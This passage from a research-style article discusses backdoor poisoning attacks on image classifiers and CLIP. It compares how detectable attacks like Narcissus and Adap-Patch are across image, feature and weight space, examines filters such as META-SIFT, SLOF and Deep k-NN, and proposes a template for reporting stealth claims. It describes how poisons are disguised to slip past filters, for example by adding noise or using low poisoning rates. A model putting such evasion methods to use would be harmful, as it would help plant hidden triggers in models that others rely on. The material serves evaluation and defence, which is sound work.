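To check whether failed attacks had distorted their rankings, the researchers left out models with an attack success rate below 60%, and then those below 80%. BppAttack still had the smallest image footprint, Adap-Patch the smallest feature footprint and Grond the smallest weight footprint. But Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one model left at the 80% limit, so the researchers retrained both attacks in those settings.

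By silhouette score, all 15 Adap-Patch models had less separated features than any of the 28 models backdoored with four older attacks. The comparison somewhat favours Adap-Patch, which poisoned 0.3% of the data while the older attacks poisoned 5%. A lower poisoning rate can reduce separation by itself. BadNets' silhouette score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.507 at 5% to 0.355 at 0.3%. Adap-Patch scored at most 0.20, so the poisoning rate explains only part of its advantage.

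Attackers who disguise their poisons from a particular filter can weaken the attack. Zeng and colleagues added noise to poisons to lower their loss on a clean model, hoping that META-SIFT would mistake them for clean images. The success rate of Narcissus fell from 100% to 5.8%. META-SIFT still selected only clean images, but that is weak evidence for the method because the attack rarely worked anymore. The BadNets test is more useful because the disguised attack still worked 88.9% of the time and META-SIFT again selected only clean images.

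### Evading a filter and getting caught by one

An attack that evades one filter may be easy for another to find. Many backdoor filters rely on class labels, which CLIP's training data do not have, and Huang and colleagues found that filters designed for labelled data can fail on CLIP poisons. Simple, general methods for finding outliers did better, because the poisons lay in unusually empty regions of feature space. One such method, SLOF, gives an image $q$ the score

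$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)},$$

where the sum runs over the $k$ nearest neighbours $o$ of the image and $d_k$ is the distance from a point to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. An image surrounded as closely as its neighbours scores about 1. If its $k$-th neighbour is three times as far away as theirs are, it scores 3. According to Huang and colleagues, this kind of detector can clean a dataset of millions of pairs within 15 minutes on four graphics processors.

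The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on the filter's recall for the attack in question. Passing the filter multiplies the odds that an image is a poison by $(1 - \text{recall})/(1 - \text{false positive rate})$. For Deep k-NN on the original feature-collision poisons, that factor is about 0.001, so an unflagged image is almost certainly not one of them. Deep k-NN caught only 39 of 500 gradient-matching poisons, which makes the factor about 0.93, so passing the filter is almost no evidence that an image isn't one of those.

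*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* tested ten defences on two datasets, adjusting the results for the dataset and for how well each attack had worked beforehand. The results of filters that search the features were related mainly to the feature footprint, while those of repairs that prune the network were related mainly to the weight footprint. No footprint predicted the outcome for every defence.

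The opposite inference, that an attack is easy to catch because a filter caught it, is just as unreliable. Researchers often give filters information that a real defender lacks, such as the poisoned class or the approximate number of poisons, and they may also choose high poisoning rates. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) deliberately tested detectors of backdoored models at a low poisoning rate, and detection rates fell well below those in the detectors' original papers, which had used much higher poisoning rates.

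At the higher poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, the existing detector MMBD reached 98% accuracy on WaNet, 78% on the label-consistent attack and 66% on BppAttack. If the 10% refers to the whole dataset, the label-consistent attacker must have altered every image in the target class, far more than the attack needs. Detection accuracy at this poisoning rate therefore does not show how well a defender would do against a careful attacker.

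A fair test of evasion would include an attack the filter is known to catch, run with the same settings. Otherwise, a bad threshold or a faulty implementation could be mistaken for a stealthy poison. The test would also include a version of the filter adjusted to the new attack. In the frequency experiments, for example, retraining recovered part of the detector's performance on smooth triggers.

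### Reporting a stealth claim

The researchers behind *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* propose a template for papers on backdoor attacks. A paper should state what the attacker controls, the poisoning rate, the accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate. It should then report measurements from each space:

- For the image, both a pixel measure and a perceptual one.
- For the features, a measure of overall separation and, where the poisons may split into groups by their original class, one that compares each group separately with the target class.
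- For the weights, how strongly the channels respond to the trigger and how much they influence the output, if the evaluator has access to the model.

A general claim of stealth needs at least one measure from each space, and a narrower claim should specify the space it covers. The researchers advise against combining the results into a single score and warn that attackers can optimise against any fixed set of measures.

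The next table applies part of the template to Narcissus on CIFAR-10, using the study's measurements. For comparison, a clean model had an accuracy of 94.7% and a UCLC of 6.09.

| Measurement | 2,500 poisons (5% of the data) | 150 poisons (0.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% | 98.9% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| Silhouette score of the poisons | 0.491 | −0.007 |
| DSWD of triggered test images | 2.23 | 1.90 |
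| UCLC | 7.37 | 6.88 |
| TAC | 6.23 | 2.15 |

The Narcissus poisons form a distinct group in feature space when there are 2,500 of them, half of the target class, but not when there are 150, although the attack works almost as well with 150. The two UCLC values differ by less than the variation the researchers saw when they retrained other attacks, so that difference is not informative. Reporting Narcissus at only one of these rates would mislead readers about how a clustering check performs against it.

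The template does not include human judgement, and image measures are a poor substitute for it. Researchers who claim that people will not notice the poisons would need to show them to inspectors one at a time, with their labels, and report both the share of poisons the inspectors missed and the share of clean images they rejected. They would also need to include crude poisons that the inspectors should catch, and collect at least a few hundred judgements. Triggered inputs would need a separate test.

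For automated filters, the equivalent entries are recall at the stated poisoning rate, the false positive rate on clean data of the same kind, and all the information the filter had about the attack. Several training runs would show whether the result depends on chance, as it did for WaNet.

The available evidence on Narcissus supports two limited claims. On CIFAR-10, 150 poisons do not form a separate cluster under the silhouette score, and professional inspectors accepted most poisons from a group of five attacks, three of them versions of Narcissus. Neither claim covers triggered inputs, whose features shift almost as much with 150 poisons as with 2,500.
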